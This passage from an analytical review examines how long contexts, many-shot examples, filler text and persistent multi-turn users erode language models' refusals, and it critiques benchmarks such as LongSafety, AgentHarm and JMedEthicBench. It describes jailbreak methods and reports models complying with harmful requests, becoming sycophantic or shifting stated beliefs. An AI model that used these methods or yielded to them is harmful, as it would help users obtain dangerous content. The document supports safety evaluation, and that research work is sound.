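*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) concludes that it is not. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian predictor must satisfy the martingale property. If it generates more data points itself and adds them to the data, its next prediction must stay the same on average, because those points contain no new information. Falck and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with simple synthetic data. The property held over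 short runs of self-generated data, but in some settings the predictions drifted over longer runs.

This result counts against the strict Bayesian interpretation more than against the curve. Bigelow and colleagues had already departed from that interpretation by adding the discount, which an ideal reasoner would not apply. The drift still matters for conversations, because their context includes the model's own output. If that output alone can shift the model's predictions, a formula that counts only examples supplied from outside is incomplete.

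Copying is another possible mechanism. Language models contain circuits, known as induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) compared copying and inference as explanations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of words that traced random walks on a hidden grid, a hidden ring, or a mixture of the two, and fitted a version of the formula with an adjustable floor and ceiling. As the share of ring text rose, the transition point for the grid moved later, which they argue copying alone can't explain. Swapping internal activations between prompts also raised the probability of some correct next words that had never followed the current word in the prompt. They conclude that copying and inference operate side by side.

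The fitted prior was also lower for the grid than for the ring, and the grid takes longer to describe. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret this as a preference for simpler structures, but with only two structures to compare, any other difference between them could explain the lower prior. The adjustable ceiling is probably the more useful addition for safety work. If a behaviour's probability levels off at 40% however many examples the prompt contains, the behaviour never becomes more likely than not, and *N** marks the midpoint of the rise.

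"Belief" in these papers shouldn't be taken too literally. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 question-and-answer pairs of first-person facts about historical figures. The more facts the prompt contained, the more often the model adopted the persona. They also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by a network's activations. The probes showed little change in what the model represented as true, even when it answered in character. Adding examples may therefore strengthen the model's tendency to answer as the persona would, while leaving what it represents as true mostly unchanged.

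### Evidence that a count of examples misses

The formula measures context by the number of examples, but several results suggest that this number is not enough. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models coin-toss results, either as a full sequence or as total counts of heads and tails. An ideal reasoner would treat the two as equivalent. The researchers then added new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved, which indicates how much weight it gave the earlier tosses. Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 tosses were weighted as if they were 20 to 53 when written out and 9 to 151 when summarised, and larger models came no closer to 64.

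In one comparison, Li, Wu and colleagues selected cases where the sequence and the summary had led to almost the same estimate. In five of six models, the same 16 new tosses then moved the two estimates by clearly different amounts. Short tests can miss this kind of difference, because two contexts that produce the same answer now can produce different answers later. The difference could also matter for agents that replace their earlier history with a summary to save space, because the summary may make them more or less responsive to what comes next than the full record would.

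The coin study also qualifies the claim that steering acts like a change in the prior. Bigelow and colleagues steered throughout the prompt. When Li, Wu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B at only a few positions, 16 new tosses removed most of the effect, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, the effect lasted about as well as that of ordinary evidence.

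How the prompt presents the examples can matter more than how many there are. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, eight pieces of reckless financial advice, presented as documents, produced no misaligned answers in Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the prompt also asked the model to continue in the same style, 68% of its answers were misaligned. *N* is eight in both cases, so the formula can describe the difference only with a different *b* or γ for each presentation. Like the power law, it also can't reproduce the weaker effect of longer prompts in the same model, because the curve can only rise when γ is positive.

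### From uniform examples to conversations

Every example in the persona experiments matched the target persona. Real conversations are mixed, and a model that usually behaves well fills its own context with good behaviour. The derivation by Bigelow and colleagues does allow for this. If *M* examples fit the persona and *K* contradict it, with *N* = *M* + *K*, then

log-odds = *b* + γ*N*⁻ᵅ(*M* − *K*).

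With the invented constants from before, 36 matching examples give a 50% probability of misbehaviour. If 9 of the 36 contradict the persona, the probability drops to 4.7%. If more than half contradict it, misbehaviour becomes less likely as the conversation grows. These predictions are untested because the experiments contained no mixed prompts.

Earlier results only partly fit the equation. Sun and colleagues found that agents became safer after a run of ordinary tasks, which is consistent with it, but Llama-3.3-70B improved even after empty exchanges, which contain no evidence to count. The equation also ignores order, so it cannot explain why one refusal at the end of a prompt should help more than 20 at the start, as the results of Chen and colleagues and of Anil and colleagues suggest.

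Free-form text is even harder to model. In *Stories in Space*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a model read stories one sentence at a time and rated how happy or sad each story was so far. In one story, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there. The researchers still favour a Bayesian interpretation, but they say the dynamics are difficult to model directly because the amount of evidence varies so much with the text. A single sentence can undo the effect of the ten before it, so the number of sentences or turns is a poor substitute for *N*.

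For conversations, some researchers have proposed dynamics in which the effect of context doesn't keep accumulating. *Drift No More?* (2025) measures how far a model's responses diverge from those of a reference model at each turn, and describes the divergence *D* by

*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*ₜ(*D*ₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ.

Here *g* is a systematic push that depends on the current divergence, η is bounded random noise, and δ is the effect of corrections such as reminders. If *g* reduces the divergence when it is large, the divergence settles around a stable level, and the paper reports such levels in its experiments. If drift settles after ten turns, a ten-turn test reveals most of it, whereas a model that is still accumulating evidence at turn ten may not have reached its transition yet.

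Models can also drift without demonstrations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. It also discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character converges on whatever its training reinforced most. On that view, training determines the character the model drifts toward, and the context only stops preventing the drift.

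The formula also assumes that the examples don't depend on the model's behaviour. This assumption fails when the user adapts, because each concession by the model shows the user which approach works and so affects the evidence in later turns. One could write a different evidence term for every turn, but the equation would then have as many unknowns as the conversation has turns, and it could not be used to predict anything until someone had measured them.

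Applying the formula to current frontier models is also conjecture. Bigelow and colleagues leave larger and more capable models to future work, and they measured the probability of an immediate "Yes" or "No", whereas many current models reason at length before answering. Reasoning can change how much weight a model gives to evidence. When three of the open models in the coin study reasoned first, they wrote down the totals, and then gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were presented as a full sequence or a summary. Among the proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full sequence.

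## Experiments that add length without demonstrations or pressure

If extra text alone made misbehaviour more likely, short tests would understate the risk even in ordinary uses, such as summarising a 50-page report, where the user neither shows the model bad behaviour nor argues with it. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter has to keep the request fixed and add text unrelated to it. Most experiments in this area do only part of this.

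### Harmful requests attached to long documents

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) pairs harmful instructions with web documents on the same subject. The benchmark has 1,543 cases, and the documents average 5,424 words. Crowd workers wrote three instructions for each document, and the researchers kept the one most likely to produce an unsafe response. Of the 16 models tested, only Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave safe responses in more than 55% of cases.

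The researchers also gave each model the instructions without the documents. All 16 models scored higher on this short version, by 12 to 61 percentage points. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Safe, with document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% |
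| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B look equally safe on the short version and are 27 points apart with documents.

However, the two columns use different scoring rules. With a document, each model answered twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. A case counted as safe only if both responses were safe, whereas the short-prompt score depends on a single response. Scores would therefore have dropped even if the documents had no effect. If GPT-4o had remained safe 73.7% of the time in each position, it would have passed both in about 54% of cases if the two responses were independent, and in at least 47.4% whatever the correlation between them. It actually passed 40.4%, so the documents did make it less safe. The same calculation gives Claude 3.5 Haiku a minimum of 79.8%, only two points above its actual score, so the scoring rule could explain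 nearly all of its decline. For Llama-3.1-8B, the minimum is 48.4%, far above its actual score of 13.4%.

The document also changes the task. A request to summarise the criminal methods in an article makes little sense without the article, and a model given the article can comply by repeating its contents. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of added length and relevant content.

### How far length can be separated from content

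Lu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from that of content, using 400 of their cases and four models. They tested each instruction alone, with random words, with a document about a different safety issue, and with its original document. The three kinds of added text had the same length. All four models were least safe with the original document. The kind of text made relatively little difference for the two Llama models, which suggests that added text of any kind weakened their refusals. It made more difference for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

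A second test varied the length of the document, keeping the most relevant paragraphs in the shorter versions. The two GPT models became much less safe by 500 words and changed little after that, as expected if relevance mattered more than length. The Llama models kept getting less safe even beyond 8,000 words, but this cannot be attributed to length alone because the longer versions also contained more material on the harmful subject.

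Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, extended the context length to 128,000 tokens, testing open Llama and Qwen models on 50 harmful questions chosen because the models refused them without preceding text. To separate length from the number of examples, they filled the 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 question-and-answer pairs (roughly 1,000, 250 or 60 tokens per pair). Compliance with the harmful questions followed total length more closely than the number of pairs, and rose sharply near 128,000 tokens.

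To separate length from content, Kim and colleagues replaced the harmful pairs with harmless ones, ordinary prose, or "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless placeholder text. On the Llama models, the harmless pairs and the placeholder text each led to at least as much compliance as the harmful pairs. The researchers conclude that context length is the main factor and that the content of the examples matters little.

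The experiment separates length from the number of examples and how harmful they are, but not from pressure, because all these comparisons kept a malicious instruction at the start of the prompt. In a preliminary test with a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted, although compliance rose somewhat near the maximum length. The results for random text therefore show that filler can make an existing attack more effective, but not that long filler alone will make a model help with harmful requests.

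Length alone also cannot predict the shape of the curves. With the malicious instruction, compliance rose at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. When prose replaced the question-and-answer pairs, the early rise came at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens in most models. If only length mattered, the early rise would have come at the same point for both kinds of text.

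According to the theory that examples act as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing, harmful examples should do more damage than harmless ones. They did in Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. After tuning, the model resisted harmful examples better and harmless ones worse. Perhaps tuning taught it to recognise a run of harmful answers as a warning sign, which is absent from harmless filler, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

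### Refusals that rise in one model and fall in another

Hadeliya and colleagues tested models on AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks with simulated tools, and inserted up to 200,000 random tokens after the task description. The harmful task itself was the only malicious instruction. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to the results section, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

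DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding and more often near the limit of its context window, while GPT-5 refused at a very high rate at all lengths. The effect of length can also reverse within one model, as with GPT-4.1-nano, which refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000. Developers therefore can't estimate a model's long-context refusal rate by adjusting its short-prompt rate by a standard amount.

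The position and type of padding also mattered. Performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task, which left the instructions close to the point where the agent began work. GPT-4.1-nano scored higher on harmful tasks with fiction as padding than with random tokens, and lowest with descriptions of other tasks. Random tokens are easy to reproduce, but few users would send them, so results with fiction or encyclopaedia articles are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

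### Matched harmless tasks

Grok's refusal rate may have fallen because the agent lost track of the request, rather than because its safety training failed. Its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, and its score on harmful tasks collapsed too, so it was doing little harm even when it didn't refuse. Confusion can also raise a refusal rate, which can then be mistaken for caution.

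The remedy is to run harmless tasks alongside the harmful ones, with the same filler in the same position. The harmless tasks should also need similar tools and a similar number of steps, or they may be easier to complete for reasons unrelated to safety. The two results then have to be read together:

| Refusals of harmful tasks | Success on matched harmless tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
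| Rise | Stable | The model has become more cautious |
| Rise | Falls | Confusion, or refusal of everything |
| Fall | Stable | Safety behaviour has weakened |
| Fall | Falls | Confusion, unless the model still completes harmful tasks |

GPT-4.1-nano illustrates this. At 200,000 tokens, its success rate on harmless tasks had halved, while its success rate on harmful tasks had fallen to about a third of its original level. If confusion halved both, something else must have reduced harmful completions by roughly another third. Extra refusals could explain that reduction, since the share of harmful tasks that the model did not refuse fell from 95% to 60%, and half of 60/95 is 0.32. This calculation is rough because some failures on harmless tasks may also have been refusals, and it doesn't show why the model refused more often.

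Refusal rates also don't show when an agent refused. Hadeliya and colleagues found that some agents refused only after using a tool, when they might already have gathered information or taken an action. In Grok 4 Fast, these late refusals made up a larger share of the total as the context grew.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on requests whose harmful purpose became clear only when a model combined several pieces of information scattered through a long text. The models generally refused the same requests when the purpose was explicit, but refused less often when they had to infer it, particularly in longer contexts. They could often find and combine the pieces in harmless versions of the task, so many of the failures came from not refusing what they had worked out. More reasoning before the answer helped only to a limited extent.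 Because the requests were disguised as well as long, the study doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

### Refusal and sycophancy in newer models

*Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, provides a cleaner test of length on models from 2025 and 2026. Its contexts describe thousands of invented star systems, guilds and creatures, and its questions are harmless. Some ask for a fact, and others state something false and ask whether it is right. Claude Sonnet 5's refusal rate on the false-premise questions rose from 15% with 2,000 tokens of context to 79% with 512,000. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate rose from 0.4% at 2,000 tokens to 35% at 256,000, then fell to 25% at 512,000.

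The fact-finding questions are a control that checks whether the model can still find information in the text. At 64,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 70% of the false-premise questions but answered at least 98% of the fact-finding questions correctly. Both kinds of question require the model to find one fact in the text, so failure to find facts can't explain the refusals at that length. At 128,000 tokens the explanation is less clear, because the model's accuracy on plain-text contexts fell to 38%.

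Longer contexts contain new entries, and questions about those entries may happen to be harder. The preprint therefore also reports results for 20 questions from the shortest context that were repeated, unchanged, at every length. Refusals still rose on these questions, but the apparent improvement in Gemini's recall between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens disappeared.

Agreement with the false premises did not exceed 8.3% for any combination of model, format and length. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, also found that length alone did not increase sycophancy. They measured how often 14 models agreed with a user's claim that the models should have corrected or challenged. Long, generic analytical text slightly reduced such agreement, while a profile of the user placed directly before the question increased it by about seven percentage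 points.

An earlier study by Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found contrary evidence when it examined sycophancy using two weeks of conversations from 38 people. MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that random text from synthetic conversations also made some models agree more, even though it contained nothing about the user. Jain suggests that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content.

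These results may conflict less than they appear to. *Prompt Design at Scale* describes work by Prasad (2026), covering more than 80,000 trials on six models, in which length reliably affected sycophancy only in smaller models. Whether the filler leaned towards agreement or correction mattered much more. Synthetic conversations are not neutral filler if the assistant in them is agreeable.

### Changes in stated views after reading

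Context may also change dispositions other than refusal and sycophancy. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models 51 political survey questions before and after the models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. In a separate condition, the models researched the same topics online. Nobody argued with the models or asked them to change their answers.

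The researchers measured stated beliefs by asking a model to choose between supporting and opposing a position, and behaviour through tasks in which each available action implied a political stance. The table shows the percentage of answers or actions that changed.

| Model | Beliefs, after reading | Beliefs, after research | Actions, after reading | Actions, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
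| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

In every model, reading changed stated beliefs more than research did. Geng and colleagues point out that the research agents collected short excerpts and summaries, so the models had much less of the original writing in context. After reading, stated beliefs generally moved towards the politics of the text, which is hard to explain as random variation.

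The researchers had the models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens from two conservative and two progressive works. More reading generally changed more answers when the works were conservative, while changes from the progressive works tended to appear early or not at all. The models' initial answers were mostly progressive, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction.

A model that reads more text also reads more arguments, so Geng and colleagues tried removing the sentences most similar to each survey question. This had no consistent effect. In a small test on ten survey topics, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, even with the 200 most similar sentences removed. The researchers infer that a text's overall framing matters more than specific information about the topic. But the remaining text was still political writing by the same author, and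 a similarity score can miss a relevant argument that uses different words.

The study did not include reading unrelated text of the same length as an activity, so the changes in actions are difficult to interpret. GPT-5 changed 10.1% of its actions after reading and 9.9% after research, although its stated beliefs changed eight times as often after reading as after research. Some of the changes in actions could be ordinary variation between two attempts at the same task. To check this, an experimenter would need to repeat the tasks after a long text on an unrelated subject, and again with no text.

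## Experiments with simulated conversations of increasing length

The filler experiments had no user who kept asking after a refusal. Researchers usually study such persistence by having a second language model play the user, since few people would hold thousands of long conversations for an experiment. Salmani and Lewis used this method for conversations far longer than those in most safety benchmarks.

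### A user who keeps asking

The study tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B, all open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Every conversation began with one of two harmful requests, for specialised medical advice or for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the request. A classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled each response safe or unsafe. Depth counts the messages of both speakers, so depth 11 is the model's sixth response and depth 101 is its 51st.

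For short conversations, the model wrote two alternative responses to every message, and the simulated user wrote two alternative follow-ups to every response. This produced a tree of conversations with 2,048 responses at depth 11. Salmani and Lewis generated ten trees for each model and request. Branching to depth 101 would be impossible, so they ran 2,500 unbranched long conversations for each model and request instead. The table shows the share of responses that the classifier labelled safe.

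| Model and request | First response | Sixth response (depth 11) | 51st response (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The safe share fell by 39 to 57 percentage points over the first six responses and by another 16 to 23 points over the next 45. In every row, at least two thirds of the total decline occurred by the sixth response. A six-turn test would therefore have revealed most of the problem in these models, while a single-turn test would have revealed almost none of it.

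The first-response figures are imprecise because each tree contains only two first responses. Ten trees provide 20 for each model and request, and even if all 20 are safe, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. This imprecision can't explain the decline in safety, because at least 39% of responses were unsafe by depth 11. The thousands of responses at that depth are also not independent, because all those in a tree descend from the same two first responses.

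The simulated user continued after unsafe responses, so these percentages include responses from conversations that had already included an unsafe one. They don't measure how many conversations stayed safe throughout, which requires estimates of the time to first failure. Because the study used only two requests, it can show that such declines happen but not how common they are. Salmani and Lewis describe it as a proof of concept.

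### What changed besides length

Salmani and Lewis warn that their results don't separate the effect of length from the effects of other things that grow with a conversation. They attribute the decline to persistence rather than turn count.

The researchers have some evidence that the decline in safe responses was not simply caused by the user becoming more aggressive. Llama Guard also scored the simulated user's messages, which generally became safer. After a depth of about 30 to 40, it labelled roughly half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the share of safe responses kept falling. If each response depended only on how harmful the preceding message was, the responses should have become safer too. The researchers suggest that earlier requests and the model's own concessions make further compliance more likely.

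A message can look harmless and still pursue a harmful goal. For example, "Please continue" is innocuous by itself but not after half an answer about weapons. The classifier's label measures how harmful a message appears, not how much pressure it puts on the model. The classifier might also score a response more harshly when its input includes the preceding adversarial conversation, which would produce some decline even if the responses stayed the same. Salmani and Lewis mention comparing scores given with and without the full conversation but don't report the results.

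Using the same model on both sides ensures that the simulated user is never more capable than the model under test. But it also means that each model faced a different simulated user, so the table doesn't provide a fair ranking of the three models. Two copies of a model may also influence each other. In the 20-turn debates of *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, copies of one model started out much like copies of other models but developed a distinct style, even when neither copy had a side to argue. When two different models debated, they tended to move towards each other's style. These debates measured style and stance rather than safety, but they suggest that behaviour at depth 101 may partly depend on which model plays the user.

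The simulated user can also drift from its role. *Drift No More?* applied its measure of divergence to models that played customers of shops and airlines, and found that reminding them of their goal reduced the divergence. Perhaps the user messages in the long safety conversations became safer because the model playing the user had partly stopped acting as an adversary. An experimenter could test this by repeating the simulated user's instructions at intervals and checking whether its messages still became safer.

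### Accumulation or the latest message

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the user wasn't trying to extract anything harmful. They first had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 characters, such as consultants and ghosts. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations in its normal role and in these other roles, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A response's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant persona.

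Three other models then each played the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. Each pairing of models had 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed near their usual persona when they helped with coding and writing. Over the same number of turns, they drifted far from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user.

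Lu and colleagues then tested how well the content of a user's message predicted the model's position in its next response. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R-squared of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous response. They conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the most recent message, not on its previous position.

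This is evidence against a simple kind of accumulation. If each message pushed the model a certain distance from wherever it already was, the message should predict the change well and the position less well. The results show the reverse. They are roughly what one would expect if position depended only on the latest message *m*ₜ and some random noise:

positionₜ = *f*(*m*ₜ) + noise

Suppose that the message accounts for 65% of the variation in position, the middle of the reported range, and that the noise is independent from turn to turn. If successive messages were unrelated, the latest one would account for about a third of the variation in the change. But successive messages resemble each other, and if the effects of neighbouring messages have a correlation of 0.55, the figure falls to 0.10, the value the study reports, without any memory of earlier turns.

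The result doesn't rule out memory either, because the latest message contains information about the earlier ones. The simulated user read the whole conversation before writing it. A user who tells the model at turn 12 that nobody else understands them may do so because of how the model responded over the previous eleven turns. The analysis also combined all four kinds of conversation, so part of the high R-squared may reflect differences between them. For example, a message about grief identifies a therapy-like conversation, and a message about a software bug identifies a coding one.

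"Dose" could mean either the amount of context that has built up or how close the conversation has come to messages that the model handles badly. If only the latest message matters, testers can take worrying messages from late in a conversation and put them in a short test. If the history matters, the model will respond more safely to those messages in the short test than it did in the conversation, so the test will understate the risk.

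Lu and colleagues also tested how closely a model's position on the axis is related to misbehaviour. They created 2,750 one-turn openings by combining the 275 roles with ten ordinary questions, and followed each opening with 440 different harmful questions. The further an opening had moved the model from its assistant persona, the more often the model gave harmful answers next. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. The role also mattered. The model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the assistant persona.

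Every opening preceded the same harmful questions, so differences in the questions can't explain this result. However, all the openings were one turn long, so the experiment shows an effect of the history's content but didn't test the effect of its length.

### Conversations that settle or recover

A longer conversation can also move a model back towards its normal assistant behaviour. In one of the case studies by Lu and colleagues, the opening message told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader might do research. After enough of these, Qwen's position returned to the normal assistant range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones. This is a single conversation, but if the effects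 of context simply added up, the extra turns should not have made the model safer while the original instruction was still in its context.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured how strongly one response predicts the next. They gave three open models sequences of related questions from existing datasets, so the user didn't adapt to the models' responses, and recorded whether each response showed a certain behaviour. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% after complying. The differences were smaller for sycophancy when the user suggested a wrong answer (25% after a sycophantic response and 11% otherwise) and for factual errors on trivia questions (44% after an error and 32% otherwise).

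Models therefore tend to keep refusing once they have refused, and to keep complying once they have complied. A model that refuses at first may be more likely to refuse later in the conversation than its average refusal rate suggests, and one that complies at first may be less likely to.

This kind of persistence fades quickly, though. Simhi and colleagues' basic model is a Markov chain, in which each response depends only on whether the previous one showed the behaviour. Conversations that open with a refusal and those that open with compliance differ in refusal rate by 57 percentage points one turn later. This gap shrinks by the same factor each turn, to about 6 points (0.57⁵) after five turns. The overall refusal rate would settle almost as quickly. A chain like this could help to explain a steep early drop in safety, but not a decline that continues for another 45 responses. Something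 slower must also be contributing, such as the simulated user's changing messages or the growing record of concessions.

The transition rates alone also can't show that one response causes the next. Simhi and colleagues ordered the questions by similarity, so a question that a model refuses is likely to be followed by one it would have refused anyway. When they shuffled the questions, the carry-over weakened. They take this to mean that persistence depends on a coherent conversation, but shuffling would also weaken the carry-over if part of it came from placing similar questions next to each other.

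Geng and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the same question before and after a conversation. Besides having models read long texts, they had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions, or had one try to persuade the other. After debates, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. When a persuader relied on factual information, the figures were 72.7% and 27.2%. Reading changed far fewer of GPT-5's stated beliefs, but those beliefs were about politics, so the comparison is loose.

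The researchers also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds. The models' stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, but their choices of action kept changing with further rounds. A two-round test would have captured most of the shift in beliefs but understated the shift in behaviour. The persuader presented more arguments in each round, so the continued change may be a response to those arguments rather than to length.

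### Per-turn scores when the request changes

Many multi-turn benchmarks report a score for each turn, but a fall in scores does not necessarily show deterioration. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 three-turn conversations in Japanese about breaches of medical ethics. Other models had written the user's messages in advance, and two judge models scored each response from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median score was 9.5 at the first turn, 6.5 at the second and 5.5 at the third.

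However, the request changes along with the turn number. In the example the paper presents as representative, the user begins with a harmless academic question, introduces a creative framing, and ends with an openly harmful request. A score of 9.5 on the harmless question is weak evidence of how the model would have answered the harmful one at the start. The harmful question asked on its own would be a better baseline. The researchers built every conversation from such a question, but the per-turn medians cover only the three scripted messages.

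The decline was also far from universal. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored above 9 at all three turns, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini stayed between 8 and 9. Three models specialised for medicine scored below 4 by the third turn. All 22 models received the same messages, so escalation doesn't cause every model to fail within three turns. Liu and colleagues stopped after three turns partly because about 74% of the conversations they had generated had ended or reached their goal by then, and they acknowledge that longer conversations might produce different trends.

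A Cisco study also found that commercial models vary widely in how often attacks on them succeed. Cisco tested 15 models on 2,006 single-turn prompts each and on a separate collection of multi-turn attacks. Across the models, attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. Cisco sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need it.

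| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models (five) | 2.19% to 3.64% | 11.16% to 16.20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 and the Claude models had similar failure rates on single prompts but not in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all 15 models, despite failing on a third of single prompts. Another Amazon model, Nova Lite, had a multi-turn failure rate 34.74 percentage points lower than its single-turn rate. Cisco calls multi-turn vulnerability "a structural property of the current frontier", which is fair in the sense that every model failed some conversations, but conversations are not always harder to withstand than single prompts.

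The single prompts and the conversations were different sets of attacks, so the gap between a model's single-turn and multi-turn results combines the effect of several turns with the effect of different content. Model settings also affect the results. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, so that it worked through a problem before answering, reduced its multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47%, a difference larger than that gap for most of the models in the table.

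### The same final message after different histories

To separate accumulation from the latest message, an experimenter can keep the final message fixed and change what comes before it. Let *r*(*H*, *m*) be the rate of misbehaviour when the model receives message *m* after history *H*, and let ∅ stand for no history. The change between the first turn and turn *t* of a conversation then has two parts:

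*r*(*H*ₜ, *m*ₜ) − *r*(∅, *m*₁) = [*r*(∅, *m*ₜ) − *r*(∅, *m*₁)] + [*r*(*H*ₜ, *m*ₜ) − *r*(∅, *m*ₜ)]

The first bracket is the effect of a different message, and the second is the effect of the history before it. Ordinary multi-turn tests measure only the total on the left. In the medical conversations with Gemma-4-26B, unsafe responses rose from 15% to 85%, an increase of 70 percentage points. If a fresh copy of the model responded unsafely to the late messages 45% of the time (an invented figure), the message would account for 30 of those points and the history for 40. Anyone with saved conversations can run this comparison by resubmitting the late messages without the history, as long as those messages make sense on their own.

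In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the model's own earlier responses from that of the rest of the history, although they measured success at tasks such as coding and mathematics rather than safety. A simulated user revealed each task piece by piece. The researchers then replayed the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier responses with "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

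The replacement also made the history shorter, so for 264 conversations they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original. Scores rose by 0.068 with the long replacements and by 0.069 with the short ones. The improvement therefore came from removing what the models had written, and shortening the context contributed almost nothing.

Li and colleagues also replaced one response at a time in 237 conversations that had produced worse results than a single complete prompt. More than half of the replacements made no difference to the result, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one replacement improved it. That share may be partly due to chance, since they tried about six replacements in each conversation. Still, it suggests that a few earlier responses can matter much more than the rest, which a count of turns would not show.

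A safety version could put the same harmful request after five kinds of history:

| History before the request | Main difference from the row above |
|---|---|
| None | |
| Neutral exchanges | More text and more turns |
| Harmless exchanges on the same subject | Relevant content |
| Earlier harmful requests, all refused | Pressure from the user |
| The same requests, with some granted | The model's own concessions |

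Each kind of history except the empty one would come in several lengths, such as 5, 20 and 50 turns, with the number of tokens matched across rows. If misbehaviour rises with length in every row, length itself is probably a cause. If it rises only in the last row, the concessions are the cause. The histories in the fourth row might lead to less misbehaviour than no history, because refusals tend to lead to further refusals.

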